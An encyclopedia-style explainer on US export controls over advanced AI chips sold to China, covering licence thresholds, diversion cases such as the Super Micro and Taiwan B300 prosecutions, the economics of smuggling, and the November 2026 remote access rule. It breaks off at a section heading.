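# State controls on the indirect acquisition of restricted AI chips, and the growth of domestic accelerators

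## Restricted chips, direct sales and indirect routes

An AI accelerator is a processor built to train or run artificial-intelligence models. The best known are the data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia. Its American rival AMD sells a competing line, and the Chinese company Huawei sells one called Ascend. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell the strongest accelerators to China. Chinese companies have continued to obtain such chips, or the use of them, by buying from middlemen, renting computing power in countries such as Malaysia and Japan, or sending their own designs to factories abroad. The US government has introduced controls on each of these practices and tightened them all in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. China limits what its companies may buy from Nvidia and promotes its own chips.

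### What the chips do

The arithmetic in a neural network is a very long series of multiply-accumulates, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. An accelerator does many thousands of these at once, far more than an ordinary processor. Most accelerators hold the numbers in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor, so that the arithmetic units spend less time waiting for data.

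Developers use accelerators to train models and to run them. Training sets the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. The developer feeds in an enormous body of text, measures how wrong each prediction was, adjusts the parameters and repeats. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of accelerators running for weeks or months, and they need fast links between them because each chip handles one part of a single calculation. Inference means running the finished model to answer a user. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training took, and many useful models are small enough to fit on one server with eight accelerators. But every question requires inference, so a popular service can use more computing in total than the training did. Inference also depends heavily on memory speed, since the chip must read through the model again for each word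 or so that it produces.

A company that gets round a ban and obtains a few dozen servers can offer a finished model to customers. Training a leading model requires a large linked cluster in one place, which is harder to collect in small lots.

US rules measure a chip's computing speed by its total processing performance, or TPP. The formula is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second, times the bit length of the numbers (how many binary digits each one has). The factor of two is there because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. Nvidia's H100, the chip behind many of the models of 2023 and 2024, performs about 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers:

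TPP = 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832

The H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the product is the same, so a maker cannot lower the score by quoting speed at another precision. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review (2026) give a TPP of 15,832 for both the H100 and the later H200, which has the same processing speed but faster memory. TPP does not count memory. The lawyers give 36,000 for the B200, from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, and 54,000 for the B300.

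Regulators also add up TPP across chips and use the total, called aggregate TPP, to set limits for whole shipments or data centres. A US rule of January 2025 let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s at 15,832 TPP each.

### Who may forbid a sale

Under its Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the United States claims authority over a controlled item even after it has left the country and reached its first buyer. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these rules. Shipping a controlled chip from California to Hong Kong is an export. If a dealer in Singapore sends such a chip on to Vietnam, that is a re-export, and if the dealer sells it to another firm in Singapore, that is an in-country transfer. Each of these can require a US licence, whatever the dealer's nationality, and Congress gave the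 executive power over all of them in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

BIS can require a licence based on the type of item and its destination, the identity of the recipient, or the use, and for advanced chips it applies all three criteria. The most important destinations are those in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China (with Hong Kong), Russia and Iran. BIS reviews some licence applications case by case and others under a presumption of denial, which in most cases amounts to a ban.

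The US government justifies the controls on national security grounds. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that models trained on advanced chips can improve the design of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants the chips in order to surpass the armed forces of the United States and its allies. The historian Chris Miller describes a broader motive in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*. He writes that US officials had already concluded in 2022 that being home to the leading AI companies and the largest data centres would strengthen American power. This motive fits the design of the controls better, because the licence requirement covers an online retailer in Hangzhou as well as a weapons laboratory.

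Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry that makes chips to other companies' designs, manufactures them. A chip could therefore go from TSMC's factory to Shanghai without entering the United States. BIS controls such shipments through the foreign direct product rule, which places a foreign-made chip under the EAR if it meets three conditions. First, the chip is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Second, it meets the performance criteria. Third, it is going to a place or company that the rule covers. Advanced foundries depend on American design software and tools, so in practice nearly every leading chip meets the first condition.

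BIS widened the second condition in October 2023. Until then, the advanced-chip version of the rule covered goods bound for China and Macau. Since then, it has also covered goods bound for several dozen other countries, and goods bound anywhere in the world for a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. The rule applies whether that company is the purchaser, an intermediate consignee or the end user. BIS removed other parts of its chip rules in November 2026 but kept the worldwide scope that this rule had acquired by then, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule applies regardless of who designed the chip, so a processor designed by a Chinese company and made by TSMC can fall under US law in the same way as an Nvidia processor.

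### The direct controls, 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 BIS first required licences to export advanced AI chips as a class to China. The requirement depended on both computing speed and the speed of the links between chips, and Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the H800, an H100 with slower links. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test, so the H800 also needed a licence, and extended the licence requirement to Chinese-owned companies in other countries.

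Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 is about a seventh of the H100's, but its memory is faster, so it is better at inference than its TPP suggests. Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, reports that the Trump administration halted sales in April 2025 and three months later assured Nvidia that it could resume them. In August 2025 Trump said that, in return, Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

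Alongside these China rules, the United States tried to require licenses for chip exports worldwide. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, days before it left office. The rule sorted countries into three tiers and also controlled the weights (the trained parameters) of the most advanced models. In May 2025, 48 hours before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to the risk-analysis firm Kharon, but the text remained in the regulations. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, found that the announcement was itself a rule, which BIS should have submitted to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, thought the finding had little practical effect but that the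 confusion was real. BIS formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 through "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", known as the remote access rule, which put narrower controls in its place.

The largest relaxation of the controls came on 8 December 2025, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip with more than six times the total processing performance of the H20. BIS put the change into law on 15 January 2026.

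### The terms for the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and it must already be on sale in the United States. AMD's MI325X qualifies narrowly, with a TPP of 20,919.

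The exporter must then certify that its total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. It must also certify that the sale will not delay any American order or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American buyers. The Chinese customer must screen its own users and keep unauthorised parties from reaching the chips over a network. Before export, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test the chips, or a sample from each batch, in that country.

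The testing requirement also lets the government collect money. The H200s come from Taiwan and must enter the United States for testing before they can go to China. The government charges a 25 percent tariff when they enter, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, a Reuters report. A tax on shipping them to China would have conflicted with the US Constitution, which forbids taxes on exports.

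The House Foreign Affairs Committee revealed that the US administration had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026 (The Straits Times, *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, 2026). But in July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Sales then picked up, and Nvidia booked $2.4 billion from licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping them to China, but gave no reason. The Chinese government had by then restricted imports of the H200, so a US licence was no longer enough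 for a sale.

### What a buyer in China can get in December 2026

| Chip | TPP | US position on a sale to China, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | Licence needed; BIS presumes denial |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | Licence needed; BIS presumes denial |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | Licence needed; case-by-case review |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | Licence needed; case-by-case review; Nvidia has stopped shipping |
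| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | Licence needed since April 2025 |
| Data-centre chips below 1,600 TPP | under 1,600 | No licence needed for an ordinary buyer |

The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia once asked for permission to sell Blackwell chips to China and the administration never granted it. The table simplifies the rules for weaker chips. Under the October 2023 criteria, a data-centre chip between 1,600 and 4,800 TPP needs a licence only if it has enough computing power per unit of silicon area, and a gaming chip below 4,800 TPP needs none. The US may refuse even weak chips to a buyer on the Entity List, its trade blacklist.

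A compliant chip is one that an ordinary Chinese buyer can get without a licence. The other chips in the table are restricted, but only for particular buyers or countries. For example, a B200 is ordinary equipment in a German carmaker's data centre but a restricted chip when the customer is ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

### Three ways round a direct sale

Indirect acquisition means getting a restricted chip, or its computing power, by a route other than a licensed direct purchase. A National Law Review article lists three routes that were open to a Chinese company before November 2026, and they differ in what crosses the border.

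**Diversion** is the physical movement of a chip to a user or country other than the one it was lawfully sold for. The chip usually passes through a chain of firms in third countries, and someone in the chain breaks US law by sending it on without a licence.

With **remote access**, the chip stays where it is and a Chinese company rents time on it over a network, sending in data and getting back a trained model or a stream of answers. The EAR were written for goods, software and technology, and BIS had advised that providing computing power was a service outside them because the provider ships nothing to the user. Chinese companies could therefore rent openly, and many did. Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote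 Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the BIS advice and calls the new rule a significant exception to it.

**Manufacture abroad under another name** works differently because a Chinese company designed the chip. The company sends its design to a foreign foundry through a front company or a partner that poses as the customer, so that the foundry doesn't recognise the real buyer, and the finished processors come back. Such a processor is a domestic accelerator, but it can also be a restricted chip, since the foundry may not deliver it to that company without a licence. The company needs no US permission to design the chip, so the offence is the unlicensed delivery.

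Buying compliant chips is not an indirect route, however many a company buys. The sale is direct and lawful, and the US government chose to permit it when it set the export limits. Those limits change, though. A Chinese company that ordered H20s in February 2025 was buying a compliant chip, but a company that got them from an unlicensed trader that May was taking part in diversion. Using a middleman does not by itself make a purchase indirect. Nvidia sells largely through server makers and distributors, and an approved Chinese customer that buys an H200 through one of them, under a licence that covers the transaction, is still making a licensed purchase.

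### A Malaysian subsidiary that buys for itself

Suppose a Chinese internet company's Malaysian subsidiary orders B200s in its own name for its own data centre. No one has made a false statement, and the chips stay where the seller delivered them.

US law has treated this as a sale to a Chinese company since 17 November 2023. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips are for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever they are delivered. BIS explained at the time that it wanted to stop such companies from setting up servers in other countries to continue training their models. Without a licence, the purchase is indirect acquisition, but it is not diversion, because the chips went where the seller meant them to go. If engineers in China then log in to the servers, that is remote access to hardware the parent owns through its subsidiary.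 Even if the subsidiary serves only Malaysian customers and nothing reaches China, the seller still needs a licence because the subsidiary's parent is Chinese.

For about a year, many sellers were unsure whether they needed a licence to sell the strongest chips to overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for these chips into another part of the EAR, so when BIS stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025, the older requirement might have lapsed too. BIS answered the question on 31 May 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the guidance said that the requirement had never stopped applying, but that "bona fide" data-centre operators could keep using the chips they already had until BIS told them otherwise. BIS did not define "bona fide".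 By June 2026, officials were worried that Chinese firms had bought Blackwell chips through overseas subsidiaries before the guidance came out, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*.

The January 2026 relaxation does not help the subsidiary either. BIS reviews an H200 application case by case when the user is in China, but presumes denial when the user is a Chinese-owned company anywhere else. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of a licence for H200s in Shenzhen than in Johor. This policy makes more sense as a way to keep every approved chip inside one supervised channel, with a tariff and a volume cap, than as a way to keep computing power away from China. Since 19 November 2026, shipping advanced chips to Malaysia has also required a licence unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in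 the United States.

### A chip sold in Singapore and resold twice

In the other case, a distributor sells a server with eight H200s to a cloud company in Singapore in March 2026. The buyer has no Chinese owner, and BIS is not enforcing a licence requirement for such sales at that time. The cloud company resells the server to a local trader, which sells it to a company in Shenzhen.

The company in Shenzhen acquired the chips indirectly, by diversion. The last sale was the breach, because it was a re-export to China without a licence. The trader was very unlikely to get one, since the case-by-case policy for the H200 covers only exports from the United States, and BIS presumes denial for re-exports of the chip. The first resale was an in-country transfer, which was lawful in March 2026 if the cloud company did not know where the server was going next. After 19 November 2026, the same resale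 would need its own licence, because the new requirement covers transfers within Singapore as well as shipments to it, with the same exception for recipients headquartered in the United States.

The answer changes with the details. If the trader sells to a Singapore hospital, no restricted buyer has obtained anything, and the resale is at most a grey-market sale, one outside the maker's authorised channels. If the Shenzhen company ordered and paid for the whole series of sales from the start, even the first sale is suspect. Under BIS's remote access rule, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a chip is "for" a Chinese company when that company is the purchaser "directly or indirectly", so the distributor needed a licence in March if it knew of the arrangement. If the trader keeps the server in Singapore and rents it to the Shenzhen company, the route is remote access.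 Eight H200s come to about 127,000 TPP, far below the new rule's threshold. For an operator above the threshold, BIS now treats a change to a prohibited use as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the server does not move.

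## Diversion through intermediaries and the grey market

Newspapers use "diversion", "smuggling", "grey market" and "black market" almost interchangeably, but a sale can be one of these without being another. Diversion depends on who ends up with a chip, while smuggling means taking goods across a border illegally, usually by hiding them or describing them falsely. A Singapore company that resells a server to the local subsidiary of a Chinese firm diverts it but doesn't smuggle it, because the server never leaves Singapore. A Chinese company that buys H200s under a US licence and hides them from Chinese customs smuggles them without diverting them, because the chips went to the licensed buyer.

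A grey-market sale may be lawful, so manufacturers use contracts to prevent it. Super Micro, a Californian maker of servers that use Nvidia's chips, sells its B300 systems in Taiwan only to approved buyers, who must promise not to re-export them or sell them to sanctioned parties, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*. Black-market sales are illegal, but whether a sale is illegal depends on which country's law applies. A Shenzhen dealer who sells an unlicensed H100 to a local buyer is breaking US law, but the Chinese police may regard it as an ordinary sale of computer equipment.

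| Sale | US export law | Chinese customs law | Maker's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trader sends H100s from Singapore to Shenzhen without a licence and declares them truthfully on arrival | Broken | Kept, unless China bars the model | Usually broken |
| A Chinese company imports licensed H200s but misdescribes them to get past China's own limits | Kept | Broken | Kept |
| A trader sends H200s to Shenzhen without a licence, described as ordinary computer parts | Broken | Broken | Usually broken |
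| A dealer authorised to sell only in Germany sells a server to a hospital in France | Kept | Not involved | Broken |

Chinese officials often overlook illicit imports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, even though their government discourages companies from buying American chips. Most of what outsiders know about the trade therefore comes from prosecutors in the United States and, since 2026, Taiwan.

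### The people in a diversion chain

The same roles recur across cases. An integrator, such as Super Micro or Dell, builds the chips into servers. A buyer of record orders the servers and lies to the integrator about who will use them. The integrator usually doesn't know this, though some of its staff may be helping. A freight handler receives the goods in a third country and sends them on. Brokers find customers in China and match them with a buyer of record. The end user in China pays, and is the hardest participant for foreign prosecutors to reach.

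Intermediaries often buy chips with money sent from the destination country. Alan Hao Hsu of Texas founded Hao Global in 2014 and left it inactive until October 2024, when it began ordering Nvidia chips from a supplier in North Carolina. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quotes the US attorney describing it as a shell company with virtually no assets. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China paid for its purchases, so the company risked very little of its own capital, although Hsu risked prison.

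### Super Micro and "Company-1"

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with diverting servers from an American manufacturer, widely believed to be Super Micro. Yih-Shyan Liaw was a co-founder and board member of the manufacturer, Ruei-Tsang Chang managed sales in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang had executives of a South-East Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, order servers as if for its own use. The servers allegedly went from the United States to Taiwan and on to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

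Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that it accounted for one in every 20 dollars that Super Micro earned in those years. The $2.5 billion covers everything Company-1 bought, though headlines tend to give it as the value of the smuggled servers. Prosecutors allege that "massive quantities" went to China, but they give a figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth was diverted. Those were the last weeks before companies were due to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, which may explain why so much was sent so quickly.

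Prosecutors say that after the real servers had gone to China, the defendants filled a rented warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas for an audit by Super Micro's compliance staff in August 2025, and reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker putting labels and serial numbers on the replicas.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His sentencing is set for 8 September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court set his trial for 2 November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro,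 which dismissed Sun and cut its ties with the other two. Sun's plea settles that a conspiracy existed, but a jury has yet to decide on the allegations against Liaw.

### Lui, Hsu and the route through Malaysia and Singapore

On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade, a small computer company near Los Angeles. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) puts the value of the servers he allegedly sent to China at more than $300 million, and an FBI official says he sold them to the Chinese government. Lui allegedly told manufacturers that his customers were in Malaysia and Singapore, where no licence was then needed, and had freight forwarders send the servers on to China.

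The prosecutors rely on bank records and emails. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), one purchase order covers 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million, or $280,000 each. A packing list gives their destination as Kuala Lumpur, but a co-conspirator later wrote in an email that all 27 had gone on to China. Earthmade also received more than $176 million in 2024 from two shipping companies in Malaysia. Lui is charged with conspiracy, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money, which carry a combined maximum of 50 years in prison.

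Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export, which the US attorney called the first conviction for diverting AI chips. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* says that Hsu and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that prosecutors estimate about $50 million worth reached China. It also reports that Hsu paid $53 million of the $160.8 million total, so agents may have stopped much of the rest before he could complete the orders.

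In a related case against Fanyue Gong, a New York businessman, prosecutors allege that the first buyers were not foreign and claimed the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries to which exports needed no licence. Workers in American warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, and the paperwork described the contents as generic computer parts. Agents seized more than $30 million worth of chips from warehouses in New Jersey in May 2025. Gong's case had not come to trial when the department announced it in December 2025.

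The Justice Department has also brought smaller cases of this kind. It has accused three defendants of seeking chips from a California supplier to send to China through Thailand (*Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*), and four people living in the United States of exporting Nvidia chips to China (*U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*).

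### Taiwan's 130 servers

Prosecutors in Keelung, a port in northern Taiwan, indicted nine people on 24 August 2026 in a case involving 130 servers with B300 chips. Seventy-four of the servers had gone to China, and the authorities seized the other 56. According to *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, the defendants include two senior Super Micro employees and a manager at Nvidia, who may be the first Nvidia employee to face legal action over the trade. Taiwan has not accused either company of wrongdoing.

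The buyer of record was Flying Tiger, a Taiwanese firm on Nvidia's list of approved customers. Super Micro's Taiwanese subsidiary required an in-person inspection for any order of eight or more servers, so Flying Tiger had to show that it had space for them. According to the indictment, the Nvidia manager and one of the Super Micro employees took colleagues to a data centre, hid from them that Flying Tiger had not leased enough space there, and reported that the inspection was complete. Forty servers later went to one Chinese customer, some directly and some through Indonesia. Another 34 went to a second customer through Indonesia and Japan.

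Prosecutors describe the manager as the "core figure" and want a five-year sentence for forgery and breach of trust. These are ordinary offences under Taiwanese law and cover the lies the defendants allegedly told their employers and business partners. If the allegations are true, in both this case and Super Micro's the company had a rule that should have caught the false buyer, but people inside the supply chain helped to get around it.

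### What C4ADS found in the paperwork

C4ADS, an American nonprofit funded mostly by the US government, searched public records for evidence of the grey-market chip trade. Tom's Hardware groups the C4ADS report's findings by type of record.

C4ADS found universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million in Chinese procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026, usually as one item in a large contract won by a small local integrator. An earlier search of several years of government records had found $6.48 million worth. C4ADS also used customs data for 2022 to 2025 to trace $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips through countries such as Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Some went from Taiwan through Vietnam, possibly because Vietnam's chip-testing plants provide a plausible reason for the trip. Two companies dominated imports into Hong Kong, and one of them traded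 $8.7 million worth in a single day in March 2025, shortly before the United States tightened its controls.

These sums come to about $21.6 million. The Super Micro defendants allegedly diverted more than twenty times as much in a few weeks. The two figures are compatible because C4ADS counted only chips that a document named explicitly. Hsu's paperwork described his chips as adapter modules and Gong's as generic parts, so a search for "H100" would miss both, as well as a procurement contract for a "computing platform". The C4ADS totals show that the trade exists and identify places where it happens, but they are a very weak guide to its size.

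C4ADS also attributes $4.6 billion to Megaspeed International of Singapore, the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in South-East Asia between 2023 and 2025. A Chinese gaming company used to own Megaspeed, and C4ADS could not establish who owns it now. The $4.6 billion needs more caution than the small sums because Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centres in South-East Asia. Many of its chips may never have left the region, and import records don't show whether a server is working in Malaysia or has moved on to China.

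### The smuggler's arithmetic

In October 2026, a rack of B300s that cost about $600,000 abroad reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, cites that price as the reason buyers are willing to take the risk.

Let *c* be the cost of a rack, *s* its selling price in China and *q* the share of racks that the authorities intercept. If a smuggler who is caught loses only the goods, the average profit on a rack is (1 − *q*)*s* − *c*. It falls to zero when

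*q* = 1 − *c*/*s* = 1 − 0.6/2.8 ≈ 0.79

Before the cost of brokers, freight and false customers, the trade would still be profitable if the authorities seized three of every four racks. If those costs add $500,000 a rack, the break-even seizure rate drops to 61 percent, which is still far above what most police forces achieve against any kind of contraband.

If each intercepted rack also brings the smuggler a penalty worth *F*, the break-even rate falls to (*s* − *c*)/(*s* + *F*). A fine of twice the $2.2 million margin on each seized rack would lower it to 31 percent. US law allows similar fines (Hao Global faced one of up to twice its gross gain), but a shell company has no money to pay them.

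Prison is harder to price. Suppose that the organiser would give up $20 million to avoid a sentence, and that every seizure leads to a conviction. The effect then depends on the size of the shipment, because the sentence has a legal maximum and the profit does not:

| Racks in the shipment | Penalty per rack | Break-even interception rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 million | 10% |
| 10 | $2 million | 46% |
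| 100 | $200,000 | 73% |

The threat of prison should therefore deter small dealers, but it does much less to deter those who move hundreds of servers. The organisers may also live beyond the reach of prosecutors. If only one seizure in four led to a conviction, the break-even rate for the ten-rack shipment would rise back to 67 percent.

A company with a lawful business can also lose its supply. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025. Losing future chips can matter more to a genuine cloud operator than a seized shipment, but it doesn't matter to a company set up for one series of orders. Nvidia also refuses to service diverted systems, and in NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* it calls smuggling "a losing proposition". However, buyers were paying the $2.8 million price without Nvidia's support, which suggests otherwise.

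In the Taiwanese case, the actual interception rate was 43 percent, as the authorities seized 56 of 130 servers. At the October prices, and treating each server as one rack, the 74 that got through would have brought in about $207 million against a cost of $78 million for all 130. Prices may have been different when the servers left some months earlier, but the scheme would have been profitable even if this estimate is far off. Because the authorities discovered this scheme, the rate for the whole trade must be lower than 43 percent unless the undiscovered schemes are very small.

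Seizures also make chips scarcer in China, which raises their price and makes the next shipment more profitable. Even when enforcement cannot make smuggling unprofitable, it can still reduce the number of chips that arrive and make buyers pay more for each one.

### Licences for five more countries

The remote access rule targets the trade earlier, at the lawful first sale. The licence requirement, in force since 19 November 2026, covers Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. WilmerHale note that shipments already on their way could go ahead under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), and could still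 change the text.

BIS chose these countries because it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion there, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links the rise in their imports mainly to data centres that rented computing power to Chinese companies. That business appeared to be lawful, so the import figures alone are poor evidence of smuggling. The prosecutions are better evidence of smuggling through these four countries, but none of the cases above ran through Brazil.

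When Lui allegedly shipped servers to Kuala Lumpur, a manufacturer was lied to about the customer. Under the rule, someone would have to repeat the lie to BIS in a licence application before the servers left, and a resale inside Malaysia would need permission too. The rule would have had less effect in the Taiwanese case, because Flying Tiger bought its servers in Taiwan and sent some of them through Japan, and neither place is on the list. It also would not apply to a buyer who pretends that the chips are staying in the United States.

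The exception for American-headquartered recipients covers the large American cloud companies, which are among the biggest builders of data centres in the region and have much to lose from a violation. But an American address alone is weak evidence of honesty, since Earthmade and Hao Global were both American companies. The rule also imposes reporting and due-diligence duties, which matter most where BIS has no licence application to examine.

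Suppliers went further than the rule required. Dell and Super Micro told buyers in the four Asian countries that Nvidia would not let their orders ship for now, according to a Financial Times report cited in Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*. Neither Nvidia nor the server makers immediately commented. A complete pause closes the route more firmly than a licence system would, but it also stops shipments to buyers who have done nothing wrong.

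### Enforcement in the transit countries

American agents cannot search a warehouse in Johor or Singapore without the host government's help. C4ADS recommended that BIS get more staff to check where chips go after they are sold, but those checks would also need the host government's help.

The transit states have mostly enforced their own laws against false statements. Singapore has investigated whether Megaspeed made false declarations about servers that it exported to Malaysia and that may then have gone elsewhere, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. The Malaysian government was investigating in November 2026 whether chips brought into the country had left again, and its trade ministry said that Malaysia would not let anyone use it to get around export controls. False-declaration laws let each government act on lies told to its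 own officials without adopting the American view of who may own a chip, but they don't apply when a dealer truthfully states that a server is going to China.

The Megaspeed investigation also shows how slowly such investigations move. The Commerce Department began looking into the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. American agents then visited Megaspeed's sites with Singapore's police and interviewed the Chinese businesswoman Alice Huang, and the Justice Department took over the criminal inquiry. In mid-November 2026 the two departments were still promising to act on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". That month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary might have held back to avoid a break with China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's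 co-founder, resigned as chief executive over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, and the board reinstated him later in November.

### Checking where a chip is

Inspectors in the Super Micro case checked boxes and serial numbers, which someone could move from one machine to another. A location check tests the chip itself. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns. The signature proves which chip replied, and the delay puts an upper limit on its distance from the server.

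A server can limit how far away a chip could be by timing its reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply with a round trip of *t* milliseconds must come from within 150 × *t* kilometres. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least about 17 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. A chip in Johor, just across the strait, could reply in one or two. Signals in real networks travel slower than light in a vacuum, so the check cannot give an exact address, but it can easily distinguish Malaysia from China.

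A dummy server would immediately fail this test, but so would a real server that was unplugged or had a broken connection. A missing response is therefore a reason to inspect, but not proof of diversion. The test would also pass a chip that stayed in Malaysia but served a customer in Shanghai.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would make location verification a condition for exporting advanced chips. It was not law in mid-November 2026, when The Korea Times reported that senators were still considering proposals to have the Commerce Department track AI chips. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Even if enacted, a mandate would mainly affect future sales, because chips already abroad would need an update that their owners might refuse to install.

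### Lost sales and burdened allies

Chipmakers and their customers object that the controls punish lawful trade to stop the minority of sales that are illegal. The November rule was hurting trade within weeks. Leon reports that sellers were looking for new buyers for thousands of B300s meant for data centres serving Chinese firms, and that B300 rental prices had fallen by about 7 percent in a month. Beijing threatened countermeasures. The controls also treat buyers unequally. A Malaysian hospital group now needs a licence for a server that an American cloud company can install in Malaysia without one. Malaysia says it welcomes investment in data centres, and it has reason to resent this difference.

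Defenders of the rule can reply that any lost sales to smugglers were never lawful. Super Micro's largest alleged diverter accounted for a twentieth of its revenue, which gave the company a commercial reason not to examine that customer closely. Chips that cannot go to South-East Asia are easy to sell elsewhere, and some Asian operators already offer their capacity to American customers. A 7 percent fall in rental prices is modest for an industry whose products were selling in China at several times their normal price.

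The reply is convincing about the chips but less so about the countries. Investigators in Singapore and Malaysia are the most likely to find a diverted server, and the United States needs their goodwill. If BIS licenses genuine customers within a few weeks, the burden is small beside the sums in the Super Micro case. But if applications sit for a year, the rule will work as a ban on local companies, and their governments will have less reason to help.

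## Remote access: renting restricted chips abroad

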